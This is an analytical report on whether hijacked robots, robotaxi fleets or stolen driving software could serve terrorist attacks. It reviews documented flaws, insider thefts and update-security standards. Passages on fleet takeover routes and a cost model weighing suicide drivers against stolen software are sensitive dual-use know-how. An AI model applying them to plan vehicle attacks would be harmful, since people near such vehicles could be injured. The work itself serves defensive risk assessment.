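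The advisory listed no fix, and still listed none in December, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. It also listed no known exploitation of any of the three flaws. In October 2025, the agency had already published an advisory on three other flaws, one of them critical, in an earlier version of the robot's software. An attacker has to be on the robot's own network, which probably means standing fairly close to a machine that soldiers or guards are using. That makes the flaw harder to exploit than one in a website, but the consequences could be worse because the people nearby may be relying on the robot.

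Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a survey of security research on remotely operated four-legged robots, calculates that a 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres per second has about 225 joules of kinetic energy (half the mass times the speed squared). That is enough to injure somebody severely. By the same formula, a two-tonne car at 50 km/h has about 193,000 joules, more than 800 times as much. A hijacked robot without a weapon or explosives is therefore a poor substitute for a car as a means of mass harm, though it can still carry things, go indoors and film.

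A wheeled robot that loses its connection can stop where it is, but a four-legged one has to keep balancing. Sabouri notes that a 50-millisecond communication delay can make it miss a step on a staircase, so an attacker who can only interrupt the signal might still make the robot fall on someone. Much of this remains inference, because Sabouri classed only 15 of the about 130 publications in the survey as peer-reviewed work with direct evidence from four-legged robots. Most of the others applied findings from cars, drones and industrial machines.

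### One vacuum cleaner's certificate

The cases with the most robots involved vacuum cleaners. These are nearly useless as weapons, but they connect to cloud servers in much the same way as more dangerous machines do.

In July 2026 a researcher known as tokay0 published a flaw in robot vacuums made by the American company SharkNinja. Each vacuum uses a digital certificate to prove its identity to the cloud service. The service checked the certificates correctly but gave them too many permissions, so somebody who extracted the certificate from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same server region. Tokay0 bought two vacuums and used the certificate from one to control the other remotely. On models with the necessary hardware, an intruder could also have seen the live camera picture, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

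Edwin Shuttleworth, who tests the security of connected devices for the company Finite State, called the flaw a confusion of authentication with authorisation (Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*). Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation determines what they are allowed to do. The flaw let an attacker with physical access to one machine gain remote access to a great many. Locks and guards would be little help, because the attacker can buy the first machine in a shop.

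Over 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one server region, and about 674,000 of those vacuums gave a reply associated with the command feature. Rogerson writes that they responded to a command probe. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) is more cautious, saying that tokay0 watched the vacuums communicate with the cloud service but did not test or break into them individually. Either way, 674,000 is an estimate of how many vacuums might have accepted such commands. There is no public evidence that an attacker used the flaw against customers.

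Tokay0 had reported the problem in March and went public after concluding that the company had not resolved it. SharkNinja then fixed it on 20 July by changing its cloud service, so owners did not have to install anything. One advantage of central control is that a company can quickly fix a flaw in its own servers for every customer, whereas an update to a robot's own software protects only the owners who install it.

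A few months earlier, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal had accidentally found a similar flaw while trying to steer a new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries and gave him access to their cameras, microphones and floor plans (Fortune, 2026). DJI has since fixed the flaw, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Azdoufal had used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with the servers. Attackers could do the same, so finding such flaws probably takes less and less skill.

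### Why a count of flaws is not a rate of attacks

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and related AI software on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises the group's first analysis, which covered data up to 16 November. Of the 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 (79 percent) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network or from nearby. Only eight describe flaws that require someone to touch the hardware. The rest presumably require some existing access to the machine's computer.

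Only 255 of the records are specific to robots, and these are more relevant here. An attacker could exploit 167 of them over a network without a login or a mistake by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127, just under half, compared with 90 percent for AI software. It judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was its own analysis and that nobody had proved such attacks.

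Some of the 128 robot records without a confirmed fix describe flaws that have been repaired, because some makers don't announce their repairs. But confirmed fixes are still much less common for robots than for AI software. This may be partly because robots are harder to update than software on a server, and many of their makers have less experience handling security reports. The records can also overstate protection, since many owners may never have installed a fix that is listed.

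None of these figures measures the chance that somebody will attack a robot. Calculating a rate of attacks requires the number of attacks, the number of machines and a period of time, and a list of flaws contains none of these. In such a list, a flaw that affects a million machines also counts the same as one that affects a hundred. The two G1 flaws each have an official identification number, but the Shark flaw had none when tokay0 published it, so a database built from official records might have missed it.

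The number of known flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019), in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*, argued that the databases of the time held too little information about robots and gave a biased picture of their flaws. A popular robot that researchers can afford will collect more records than an expensive one that nobody outside the company has opened, even if the expensive one is less secure. AI is now making the search much easier. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Anthropic showed on the day of the database's launch that its Claude models could find 11 of 21 known historical bugs in a body of code without hints, and could also find new ones. If researchers use such models to search robot software, the number of known flaws could rise steeply even if attacks do not.

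A software flaw can be severe without any reported attacks. In 2026 a researcher at the security company Claroty found that an outsider could run commands on Universal Robots' factory robot arms without logging in. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, according to TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'*. The maker released a fix, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw. An attacker would first have needed to reach the robot's network, which company firewalls normally prevent. Severity scores measure what a flaw would allow, and analysts rate the feasibility of an attack separately.

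The database is evidence of where the weaknesses are. If most known flaws can be exploited without physical contact, makers who concentrate on locks and casings are protecting the wrong part of the machine.

### Stopping a fleet and steering it

Fleets differ from single cars because the machines in them can be hijacked together through a shared flaw. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 4,000 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of being hijacked in a given year. If the cars have nothing in common, the owner should expect about four separate hijackings a year. If one shared flaw exposes them all, the average is still four a year, but only because somebody takes all 4,000 cars in one year out of 1,000 and none in the rest. A low rate of past incidents is therefore less reassuring for a fleet than for the same number of unrelated cars.

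Different robots can share software and credentials. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the official record of the flaw that Makris and Finisterre found, attributes the flaw's presence in four models to shared firmware (the basic software built into a device) and traces all of Unitree's models to one original body of code. Sabouri contrasts Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot, which has separate keys for each device, with Unitree robots that have had credentials valid across the fleet. The survey also describes a service that kept Unitree robots constantly connected to the maker's servers, possibly without their operators' knowledge.

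A breakdown in Wuhan, China, is the clearest example of a common failure in driverless cars. At 20:57 on 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, began to stop on main roads and elevated expressways, according to TechNode (2026). Some stood in the fast lane with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic police officer said in a video cited by Reuters that at least 100 cars were affected. The police reported no injuries and blamed a "system failure" after a preliminary investigation. Neither they nor the news reports called it an attack, and in September Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* still described it as a malfunction.

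The support staff seem to have been overwhelmed. One passenger's screen showed a five-minute wait for staff, AP reported, but nobody came. The passenger pressed the emergency button, was told help was on the way, and eventually opened the door and got out. Another was stuck for nearly two hours, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). A controlled stop is meant to be safe, and usually is for one car on a quiet street. It is much less safe in the fast lane of an expressway, or when 100 cars stop at once and block an ambulance.

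A single fault can therefore stop a large part of a fleet. What happened in Wuhan is not evidence that an outsider could cause such a fault on purpose. Doing so does seem much easier than steering the cars, because an attacker would only have to break something they all depend on, and the cars' own safety design would then make them stop.

To steer 100 cars at once, an attacker would need to send each car its own stream of commands, because each is in different traffic, and either satisfy or switch off the checks that reject dangerous paths. It would be simpler to change only the cars' destinations and let them drive themselves. Attackers did something similar in Moscow in September 2022, when they used false bookings to send dozens of human-driven Yandex taxis to the same area, causing a traffic jam. Driverless cars redirected this way would presumably still brake for pedestrians.

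Remote assistance is another point of access that a whole fleet shares. An intruder with a stolen staff login would have the same powers as a dishonest employee. The companies say their staff can drive a car only slowly or not at all, so either person could probably delay, misdirect or stop cars, but not ram anything at speed.

An attacker does not always need a login to interfere with remote assistance, because the staff can handle only a limited number of requests at once. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and the company acknowledged that the delays had added to congestion. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty. With that many staff, if 700 cars asked for help at the same time and each request took a minute, the last cars would wait about ten minutes.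 No attack caused the San Francisco backlog, but anything that confuses many cars at once could have the same effect.

An attacker who could install altered software across a fleet would escape most of these limits, since each car would then drive itself through traffic while serving the attacker's aim. Miller and Valasek did this on a small scale in 2015, getting from the Jeep's entertainment system to its brakes partly because one chip accepted altered software without checking for a signature. On a car that does check, the attacker would need the maker's signing key or a flaw in the check. They would also need to understand the driving software well enough to change what it does without breaking it, which is much harder than unlocking a Kia.

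## Can the software be stolen and reused, and would a group want it?

Employees have copied driving software or designs from Google, Apple, Tesla and the French car-parts company Valeo, but none of them is known to have done it for a terrorist group. Most were leaving for a competitor. A terrorist group that obtained the files would still have to get the software working on a different vehicle. It would also need a reason to do that work, since almost anyone can drive a van.

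### Thieves with staff passes

Anthony Levandowski was a founding member of Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, and led its lidar team. He resigned without notice in January 2016. Prosecutors alleged that in the months before, he had downloaded files from Google's secure servers, including circuit board schematics and instructions for installing and testing lidar. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2019), he was already involved with two competing companies, and Uber soon agreed to buy one of them and hire him.

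Levandowski pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts, and in August 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, calling it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. The count concerned an internal document tracking the project's progress. Levandowski admitted taking it to benefit himself and Uber, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Waymo had already sued Uber and settled for $245 million in Uber shares, the technology site Gizmodo reported, though Uber always denied that Waymo's secrets had reached its servers. So the best-known theft in the field largely involved lidar hardware, and the document behind the conviction could not have been used to drive a car.

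Three engineers on Apple's secretive car project have also faced charges. In 2018 the authorities arrested Xiaolang Zhang, who designed and tested circuit boards, at San Jose airport as he was about to fly to China to join the electric carmaker Xpeng, Fortune (2022) reported. Prosecutors accused him of downloading a 25-page document with drawings of a circuit board to his wife's computer. He pleaded guilty and received 120 days in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024). Jizhong Chen, a hardware engineer, faced charges in January 2019 over files containing manuals and schematics, as Laursen reported in *Apple Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Car Secrets* (2019).

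Weibao Wang allegedly took far more software than either of them. *United States of America v. Weibao Wang* (2023), the US Department of Justice's indictment, accuses him of stealing the project's entire source code, and lists its motion planner, behaviour planner and object tracking separately. In November 2017 Wang accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company that was developing self-driving cars. He waited more than four months to tell Apple that he was leaving, and did not say where he was going. In May 2018, after he had left, Apple staff reviewed access logs and saw that he had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days there. Agents searched his home in June and found the source code among his files. Wang told them that he had no plans to travel, but flew to Guangzhou that night.

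The indictment's allegations are unproven but unusually specific. They date the theft of the source code to August 2016, about five months after Wang joined Apple. If that is right, roughly 21 months passed before anyone at the company noticed. Apple had trained its staff in secrecy and restricted access to its databases, yet about 2,700 employees could open at least one of them.

Mohammad Moniruzzaman worked on parking software at Valeo until August 2021, then joined the chipmaker Nvidia. *Nvidia sued for ‘stealing’ trade secrets from German arm of Valeo* (Silicon Republic, 2023) reports Valeo's claim that he downloaded tens of thousands of files and 6 gigabytes of source code before the move. In 2022 he shared his screen during a video call with his former colleagues, who recognised Valeo's code, according to Fortune (2023). German police searched his home that May and found confidential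 Valeo documents pinned to the walls of his workspace. A German court convicted him in September 2023.

Whether Nvidia benefited is still disputed. Nvidia said it removed everything Moniruzzaman had added to its software, but Valeo said the removal was incomplete. A German court found that Valeo had not shown that Nvidia possessed any of Valeo's secrets. In *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Nvidia on some points in August 2025 but left the main question to a jury. The companies settled that December, before a jury decided it, and did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025).

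Tesla's case against Guangzhi Cao, an engineer who moved briefly to Xpeng, also ended in a settlement. Cao admitted copying source code for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to a personal cloud account. He apologised and paid a token sum, Daniel Ren reported in the South China Morning Post. InsideEVs' *Comparison Of Source Codes Proves Xpeng Didn't Use Tesla IP* goes further than its evidence supports, since it relies on a statement from Xpeng's own American unit. Still, Tesla never sued Xpeng, and it would have had good reason to if it had found its code there.

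A theft at KAIST, a South Korean research university, fits the commercial pattern least well. A professor there joined the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese state recruitment programme, and passed 72 files, including research data on lidar, to Chinese professors between 2017 and 2020. South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a two-year sentence, according to The Korea Times' *Two-year prison term upheld for KAIST professor who leaked autonomous tech* (2024).

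Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* reports that plaintiffs filed about 1,500 trade-secret cases of all kinds in US federal courts in 2025, up 20 percent in a year. The prominent cases of 2026 involved related technologies. World IP Review's *Tesla settles Proception dispute as robotics tensions rise* reported in July that Tesla had settled with the robotics start-up Proception. In August a federal judge upheld a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing secrets about AI chips but acquitted him of espionage. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge found the evidence too weak to prove that he had colluded with the Chinese government. The judge also found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which suggests that an insider can take secrets from Google without being well organised.

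All seven people in the driving cases were insiders, and at least five had joined or were about to join a competitor. This supports the view that the known thieves served commercial rivals, with the KAIST professor as the clearest exception. It is weaker evidence about thieves in general, because almost all of these cases come from courts. A company can sue a former employee whose name it knows and whose new employer has money, but it usually cannot sue an anonymous hacker and may prefer not to disclose the break-in.

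Valeo's engineers caught Moniruzzaman because his new job brought him back into a video meeting with them. A terrorist group would have no such contact with the company it stole from, so the company would have to rely on something like Apple's access logs to detect the theft.

A terrorist group could try to recruit an insider. About 5,000 Apple employees knew about the car project in April 2018, and prosecutors have charged three people who worked on it. But most of the known thieves had a well-paid job waiting, which a terrorist group cannot offer. It would need a sympathiser or somebody it could bribe or threaten, and such people are presumably much rarer than engineers who want to take their work to their next employer. I worry somewhat more about what happens to the files after they are stolen. Cao kept Tesla's code in a personal cloud account, and agents found Apple's code in Wang's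 home. An outsider who could not break into Apple might well break into an engineer's home computer, although there is no sign that anyone did so in these cases.

### Getting a copy to drive something else

*A Technological Perspective on Misuse of Available AI* (2024) points out that an AI system needs data, a goal, and an interface through which it senses and acts on the world, as well as algorithms. Someone who copied a robotaxi's source code would have most of the decision-making part and perhaps little else. There is no known public test of stolen robotaxi software in another vehicle, so any estimate of what supplying the rest would take relies largely on engineering reasoning.

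The perception models were trained on data from particular cameras, radars and lidars, mounted in particular places. On a taller van with different cameras, the same street produces different data, and a model may miss a cyclist it would have recognised from the taxi. The group would have to obtain matching sensors or retrain the models on recordings from its own sensors, which takes labelled examples and computing power. Labelling is a lot of work, and Wang's whole team at Apple worked on ways to speed it up.

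Even matching sensors need calibration, which means measuring where each one sits and which way it points so that the software can combine their readings. If a sensor points one degree off its recorded direction, an object 50 metres ahead appears about 0.87 metres to one side of its true position. At 100 metres the error is about 1.75 metres, half the width of a typical lane, so a car parked at the kerb could appear to be in the van's path.

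The planner is similarly limited, because its paths suit one type of car. A loaded van takes longer to stop and turns less sharply, so somebody would have to adjust the planner's assumptions and write a new vehicle interface. Many older vans also have no computer-controlled steering.

Maps limit where a stolen copy of the software could be used, since a map of Phoenix would be useless in Paris. The maps' age is probably a smaller problem than it sounds, because most kerbs and junctions stay where they are for years and the software already has to cope with roadworks.

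Keys may matter less than one would expect, because a group that owns its van does not need the maker's signing key. If the thief took the model files from a car, the group might still need a different key to decrypt them. Someone who copies files from a development server, as Wang allegedly did, may get them in readable form, since the company's own engineers have to work on them.

A copy could also do without much of the cloud service. It would not need to take bookings and, if Waymo is right about its own cars, could drive without a constant connection. Connecting to Waymo's servers would require valid credentials and could reveal the van's location, so the group would probably keep its copy offline. The group would then lose updates and the help of Waymo's remote assistance staff when the van stopped in a situation it could not resolve. A member of the group could watch by video and take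 over, but a group with a working remote control has much less use for stolen driving software.

These obstacles would prevent anyone from running a taxi service, but a terrorist group could accept much less reliable software. In a hypothetical example, a badly adapted copy gets stuck or crashes at random, once every 10 miles on average. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would have 40,000 failures daily, but the chance of completing a single five-mile trip would be e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 61 percent. A group therefore would not necessarily need the enormous effort behind a commercial robotaxi to carry out one attack.

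To reach even that level, the group would need people who understood the software. The Valeo case is the closest thing to a test of how useful stolen code is to experts. Moniruzzaman knew the code, joined one of the world's richest technology companies, and kept working on the same Mercedes project, for which Valeo supplied the ultrasonic sensors. By Valeo's account, Nvidia's parking software still had "disaster" failures in March 2023, eighteen months after he arrived. Valeo argued that the software's rapid improvement by June suggested Nvidia had used the stolen code. Nvidia had put him on leave ten months before the failures and said it had removed his work, so the failures may show only how the project went without him. The case is therefore weak evidence of how long reuse takes, but even Valeo did not describe reuse as simply copying the files and running them.

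A rival can also benefit from stolen code without running it. The court noted that misappropriation includes using a secret as a starting point or to learn which pitfalls to avoid. This is very useful to a company with hundreds of engineers but of little use to a group with none. An experienced engineer who joined a terrorist group might therefore be more dangerous than the stolen code.

AI coding tools are weakening the protection that this shortage of engineers provides. Tools like the one that helped Azdoufal with his vacuum cleaner could also explain unfamiliar driving code or rewrite it for another computer. They would help less with physical work, such as fitting sensors and recording data on real roads.

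A drone autopilot is much easier to move from one machine to another. Its developers expect customers to build aircraft of many shapes and sizes, so they provide settings for the number and arrangement of the motors. The autopilot can also correct for differences between machines. It measures how the aircraft is tilting, compares that with the tilt the pilot wants, and changes the motor speeds to reduce the difference. If a motor is weaker than expected, the aircraft keeps tilting and the autopilot increases the correction. A perception model usually gets no such feedback, because no immediate signal shows that it has missed a cyclist. The sky also has fewer obstacles than a street, and an aircraft can stay level without a map.

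### Software that nobody has to steal

Developers give a lot of this portable software away. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argue in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) that the debate about open AI has largely overlooked robotics. They accept that openness speeds up research and lets scientists check one another's work, but think it also makes harmful robots easier to build.

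One of Righetti and Boulanin's examples is ROS, an open collection of robot software that began as a civilian project and now has a military version, ROS-M. Another is Betaflight, open-source flight-control software for multi-rotor drones. Ukrainian manufacturers use it widely in kamikaze drones. The third is ground-control software, which lets an operator plan and follow a flight from a computer. The Islamic State has used an open-source program of this kind with commercial drones, and Righetti and Boulanin connect such misuse with efforts to defeat no-fly zones.

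Only the last of these examples involves a terrorist group. The others show armed forces and their suppliers adopting civilian software, and Righetti and Boulanin say that military use is not necessarily misuse. Their examples show that open robot software can easily be used in weapons, but they are much weaker evidence of how many terrorist groups needed it. The groups in the Sahel have mostly managed with ordinary quadcopters that come with software installed.

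Righetti and Boulanin describe published work as more or less "misuse-ready", depending on how much effort somebody would need to turn it to harm. A theoretical paper is less misuse-ready than a mature software package, and research on swarms is more useful to an attacker than research on surgical robots. They also note that even an expert can find code and data hard to reuse without proper testing and documentation. *A Technological Perspective on Misuse of Available AI* makes a similar point with a scale that runs from a vague description to working code, trained models and detailed tutorials. Resources further along the scale take less skill to reuse.

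By this standard, a stolen copy of a robotaxi's code is worth little to a group. The code may be mature, but its engineers wrote it for colleagues and for one kind of car, while Betaflight's developers write theirs for strangers to use. Open driving software also exists for cars, and much of what I have said about sensors, calibration and vehicle interfaces applies to it too.

Reuse could become easier. Righetti and Boulanin warn that open models are becoming more general and can work across different robot bodies and sensors, so they need less engineering for each new use. If somebody released a driving model that adapted itself to almost any vehicle with a few cameras, most obstacles to reuse would shrink at once, and a group would not have to steal the software. I think the spread of such models matters more to this threat than the security of any one company's source code.

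Even so, Righetti and Boulanin oppose closing research "unilaterally or indiscriminately", which they say would be very damaging. They argue that openness is a matter of degree. Researchers can leave out the most dangerous details, release a system in stages, limit its functions, or give it only to people who identify themselves and state their purpose, as gene synthesis companies already require. They also want universities to teach students about misuse, journals and funders to reward researchers who assess it, and the profession to agree on uses it will not support.

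The earlier paper offers a good argument for this middle course. It notes that many inventions come from people who use technology in ways its makers never intended. A rule against all unintended use would stop them along with the terrorists. But the middle course mostly affects future releases. Nobody can recall the copies of flight-control software already in circulation, and a terrorist group will not obey a licence that forbids weapons. Righetti and Boulanin concede that voluntary red lines may not provide a firm legal basis for holding violators to account. They also write that home-made mobile weapons are already within reach of any motivated group. If so, restricting new work can only withhold abilities that such groups do not yet have, such as finding targets without a pilot.

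Deciding which work to restrict is also hard. Righetti and Boulanin give an example risk matrix in which the assessor scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies them. An unlikely but very severe misuse scores 3. The matrix labels this "medium", which would call for measures to reduce the risk, but the key beneath it puts scores from 1 to 3 in the "low" category, which may call for no action. The inconsistency is probably a slip, but it affects the box where a terrorist attack with stolen or open driving software would fall.

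### Why not just find a driver?

James Black, an analyst at the research organisation RAND Europe, set out both sides of this question in a January 2018 commentary for the security website The Cipher Brief, which RAND republished in part as *Autonomous Vehicles*. On one side, a driverless car bomb doesn't need a volunteer to park the car and escape, or to die in it, as a conventional one does. Black also cited a Finnish security company, F-Secure, which reported "concrete evidence" that the Islamic State was considering self-driving cars for bombings and ramming attacks, though he did not describe the evidence. A driverless car could also carry drugs or weapons without a courier. I think that makes it more attractive to smugglers than to most terrorists, since smugglers make many trips and a courier who is caught may talk.

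Black, however, pointed out that somebody who wants to ram a crowd needs little more than a driving licence to hire a vehicle, or the ability to steal one. To do the same with a driverless car, the attacker would have to override its collision-avoidance systems, which Black thought was beyond most individual terrorists. He also suggested that such attacks could become harder as driverless cars replaced ordinary ones.

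Both sides of the argument have held up fairly well. The Islamic State tested an unmanned car, which shows real interest. But it kept using suicide drivers in large numbers, and armed groups since then have mostly chosen cheap drones with human pilots. Black's argument about skill is now the most dated, because AI tools help amateurs find flaws that once would have needed an expert.

Comparing the average cost of a successful attack with and without a driver shows what would have to change. Let *m* be the cost of the vehicle and other preparations for each attack, *R* the value the group places on a driver it expects to lose, and *S* the one-off cost of obtaining and adapting driving software, which can be spread over *n* attacks. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* with a driver and *q* with the software, the average cost of a success is (*m* + *R*)/*p* with a driver and (*m* + *S*/*n*)/*q*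 with the software.

This example uses invented values of 10 for *m*, 5 for *R* and 100 for *S*, with a 90 percent chance of success for the driver and 60 percent for the software. For a single attack, the driver costs about 17 per success and the software about 183. The software would be the better choice only if the group valued its driver at more than 155, which is 31 times the assumed value. If the group planned 20 attacks, the software would cost 25 per success and would be the better choice if a driver were worth more than 12.5. Stolen software therefore suits a group that is short of people but plans many attacks, and few groups fit that description. Such a group would also have to acquire 20 suitable vehicles without attracting attention.

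Recruits are scarce in some places, and the Islamic State saw its remote-controlled car as a way around that. But scarcity alone does not give a group a reason to want stolen driving software, because remote control also spares the driver and needs no perception or planning software. Someone who wants to deliver an object without being present can also hire a robotaxi or fly a drone. Stolen driving software has to be better than all of these alternatives, and most of them are much cheaper.

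The main advantage of autonomous software over remote control is that it needs no radio link. If defenders often jammed the signal between the operator and the machine, groups would have a strong reason to want a machine that could finish the journey without an operator. Groups in the Sahel have had little such reason so far, because defenders there have rarely used counter-drone equipment. Jamming is still worth doing because it stops some attacks, but defenders who rely on it heavily should expect their opponents to look for more autonomous machines.

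Groups may not weigh difficulty against results in this way. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, and it chose a weapon far harder to make than a conventional bomb. Some groups want novelty for its own sake or for the fear and publicity it brings. The first attack with a driverless car would get enormous attention, and a group might accept a high chance of failure for that.

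Most groups seem to adopt new technology more cautiously. The Islamic State used hobby drones to support the car bombs it already had. Groups in the Sahel took years to begin drone strikes, but then sometimes copied one another's new abilities within months. If groups adopted driving software the same way, their preference for cheap and familiar methods could keep them from using it for years, but could do little to stop them once one group had shown the others an easy way to use it.

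Ordinary vehicles may also become a less easy alternative. Black's comparison depended on a car that does whatever its driver wants. If automatic braking becomes good enough to stop a driver from ramming a crowd, and older cars without it become rare, an attacker would have to defeat software with either kind of vehicle. That is a long way off because cars stay on the road for many years, and until then a group can use an old one.

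## Which controls prevent takeover and reuse?

Takeover is easier to prevent than reuse, because the maker can still influence the machine. The maker decides what software its cars accept, whose commands they obey and how fast they may go. Most controls against reuse have to work before anyone steals the files.

### Making the software hard to copy

The known thieves of driving software were insiders who already had passwords, so the most useful control is probably to let fewer employees open the files. Presumably few of the roughly 2,700 Apple employees with access to the car project's databases needed everything in them. A company can give engineers only the parts they work on, require a colleague's approval for large downloads, and set alerts for unusual copying. These measures also slow down honest engineers, so companies are tempted to relax them.

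Logs help only if somebody reads them in time and a thief cannot erase them. *KI-Systeme schützen, Missbrauch verhindern*, a German white paper by Beyerer and Müller-Quade on preventing the misuse of AI, describes a fictional medical laboratory whose database accepts new entries but never changes or deletes old ones. Software then checks the entries for anything unusual, such as changes outside working hours. The same method would suit a store of model weights, where an alarm on the day of a theft is far more useful than a complete record two years later.

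A thief who takes a car apart should find only encrypted files, which nobody can read without the key. Encryption achieves little if the key is on the same disk, so makers can keep the key in a protected chip that decrypts or signs data on request but never releases the key.

Encrypting the model protects it better when the machine is switched off than when it is running. To drive, the computer needs the model in readable form in its memory, and an intruder who controls the computer may be able to copy it. Some chips have a separate protected area that reduces this risk. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers ran an update program inside such an area, assuming that an attacker already controlled the ordinary operating system. A driving model needs far more memory and speed than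 an update program, so it is probably harder to protect this way.

Secure boot checks the software each time the computer starts. A small, unalterable program built into the chip holds the maker's public key or a fingerprint of it. This program checks the signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after, and so on up to the driving software. If somebody has changed a program, its signature no longer matches, and the computer stops or loads a known good version. Hagen and colleagues mention protocols that extend this check to the whole vehicle, so that the car can confirm at start-up that the maker approved each component.

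Secure boot does not prevent reuse on another machine, and it can miss an intruder who exploits a flaw after the car has started.

The cloud service is the last barrier to using copied software. A car can prove its identity by signing a message with a key that only its protected chip holds. Someone who copies the software does not get that key, so the copy cannot log in as the original car. The service must also limit what each identity may do, a control that SharkNinja's servers lacked for its vacuums.

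This check does not apply to a copy that runs offline. It also does not apply to a drone built with open-source flight software such as Betaflight, because no manufacturer's servers could refuse it service.

### How a car checks an update

The update system needs especially strong protection because it reaches every car in a fleet. An ordinary software signature has two weaknesses. If the maker signs all its software with one key, anyone who steals that key can sign software for every car. Signatures also don't expire by themselves, so an old version with a known flaw still passes the signature check.

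Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, addresses both weaknesses. Hagen and colleagues report that many in the industry consider it the de facto standard. It uses two servers. The Image repository holds all the approved software, and people manage it with signing keys kept offline. The Director repository decides which software each car should install. It responds to cars automatically, so most of its keys have to be online.

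Each server has four signing roles with separate keys. The Root role signs a list of the public keys that cars should trust for all four roles. The Targets role signs a description of each piece of software, including its length and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The Snapshot role signs a list of the descriptions that belong together, and the Timestamp role signs a short notice of whether anything is new.

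The Uptane standard sets out the checks in detail. Somewhat simplified, an update goes like this:

1. The car's main computer sends the Director a signed list of the software on the car's computers. The Director compares the list with its own records and should refuse the request if they disagree.
2. The main computer gets the time from a secure source, so that nobody can pass off expired files as current.
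3. It downloads the Director's signed files. It rejects any that have a bad signature, have expired, or are older than the ones it already has.
4. It checks the Image repository's files in the same way, and confirms that both servers describe the software identically.
5. The computer that will run the software checks that it suits that type of hardware and that its release number is no lower than the current one. It decrypts the software if necessary and confirms the length and hash.
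6. It installs the software, for example while the car is parked, and reports the result.

If a check fails, the computer abandons the update and reports an error.

A thief who steals the Director's online keys could still withhold updates or choose a harmful combination of genuine versions, but a computer that makes all these checks would reject any software that the Image repository had not approved. Some of a car's smaller computers are too slow to make every check, so Uptane lets them check only the Director's Targets file. According to Uptane's deployment guide, a thief with the key that signs that file and access to the car's internal network could make such a computer install malicious software.

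The Image repository's keys are more valuable, so the guide recommends requiring signatures from several of them at once. For example, the Root role might need signatures from five of eight administrators, and the Targets role signatures from three of four keys. If each key had a 1 percent chance of leaking in a given year (an invented figure), independently of the others, the chance of at least three of the four leaking that year would be about 4 in a million, and the chance of at least five of the eight leaking would be about 5 in a billion. Real leaks are not independent. If all eight administrators keep their keys in one safe, a single burglary exposes all of them, so the guide also recommends storing each key separately.

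In *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) found all five known flaws in Uptane's design and six new ones. The standards body acknowledged the findings and suggested changes. Those changes may have been slow to reach the official text. In May 2025, *Uptane* (2025), an entry in a directory of standards, still pointed to version 2.1.0, whose deployment guide dates from June 2023.

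Hagen and colleagues describe a more encouraging practical test from 2023, in which Kirk and colleagues attacked a reference version of Uptane on a hardware test bench. The defences worked against the attacks that the researchers had modelled. When the researchers left out certain checks, such as those for expired files, some attacks became possible, including one that keeps a car on old software. Carmakers write or buy their own versions of Uptane, so a test of the reference version is weak evidence that a particular car performs every check.

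Hagen and colleagues used a proof tool to show that the design of UniSUF, another update system, meets a list of security requirements. One of the researchers had helped design UniSUF. The proof covers only the design and assumes sound cryptography and a trusted root certificate already in the car, so it cannot rule out coding mistakes or theft of the root key.

No update system of this kind can detect malicious code that an intruder hides in the software before the maker signs it, because the signature will be valid and every check will pass. Visalom, Antoci and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Empirical Study on the Security of the Uptane Standard* that Uptane secures only the delivery of updates and does not look for malware. The maker therefore needs other controls to protect the computers on which it writes and builds its software.

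### A copied image on another computer

The maker's signature does not stop a thief who copies the complete software image from one robotaxi's driving computer and tries to load it onto the same type of computer in another taxi of the same model. The image is unaltered, so its signature is still valid.

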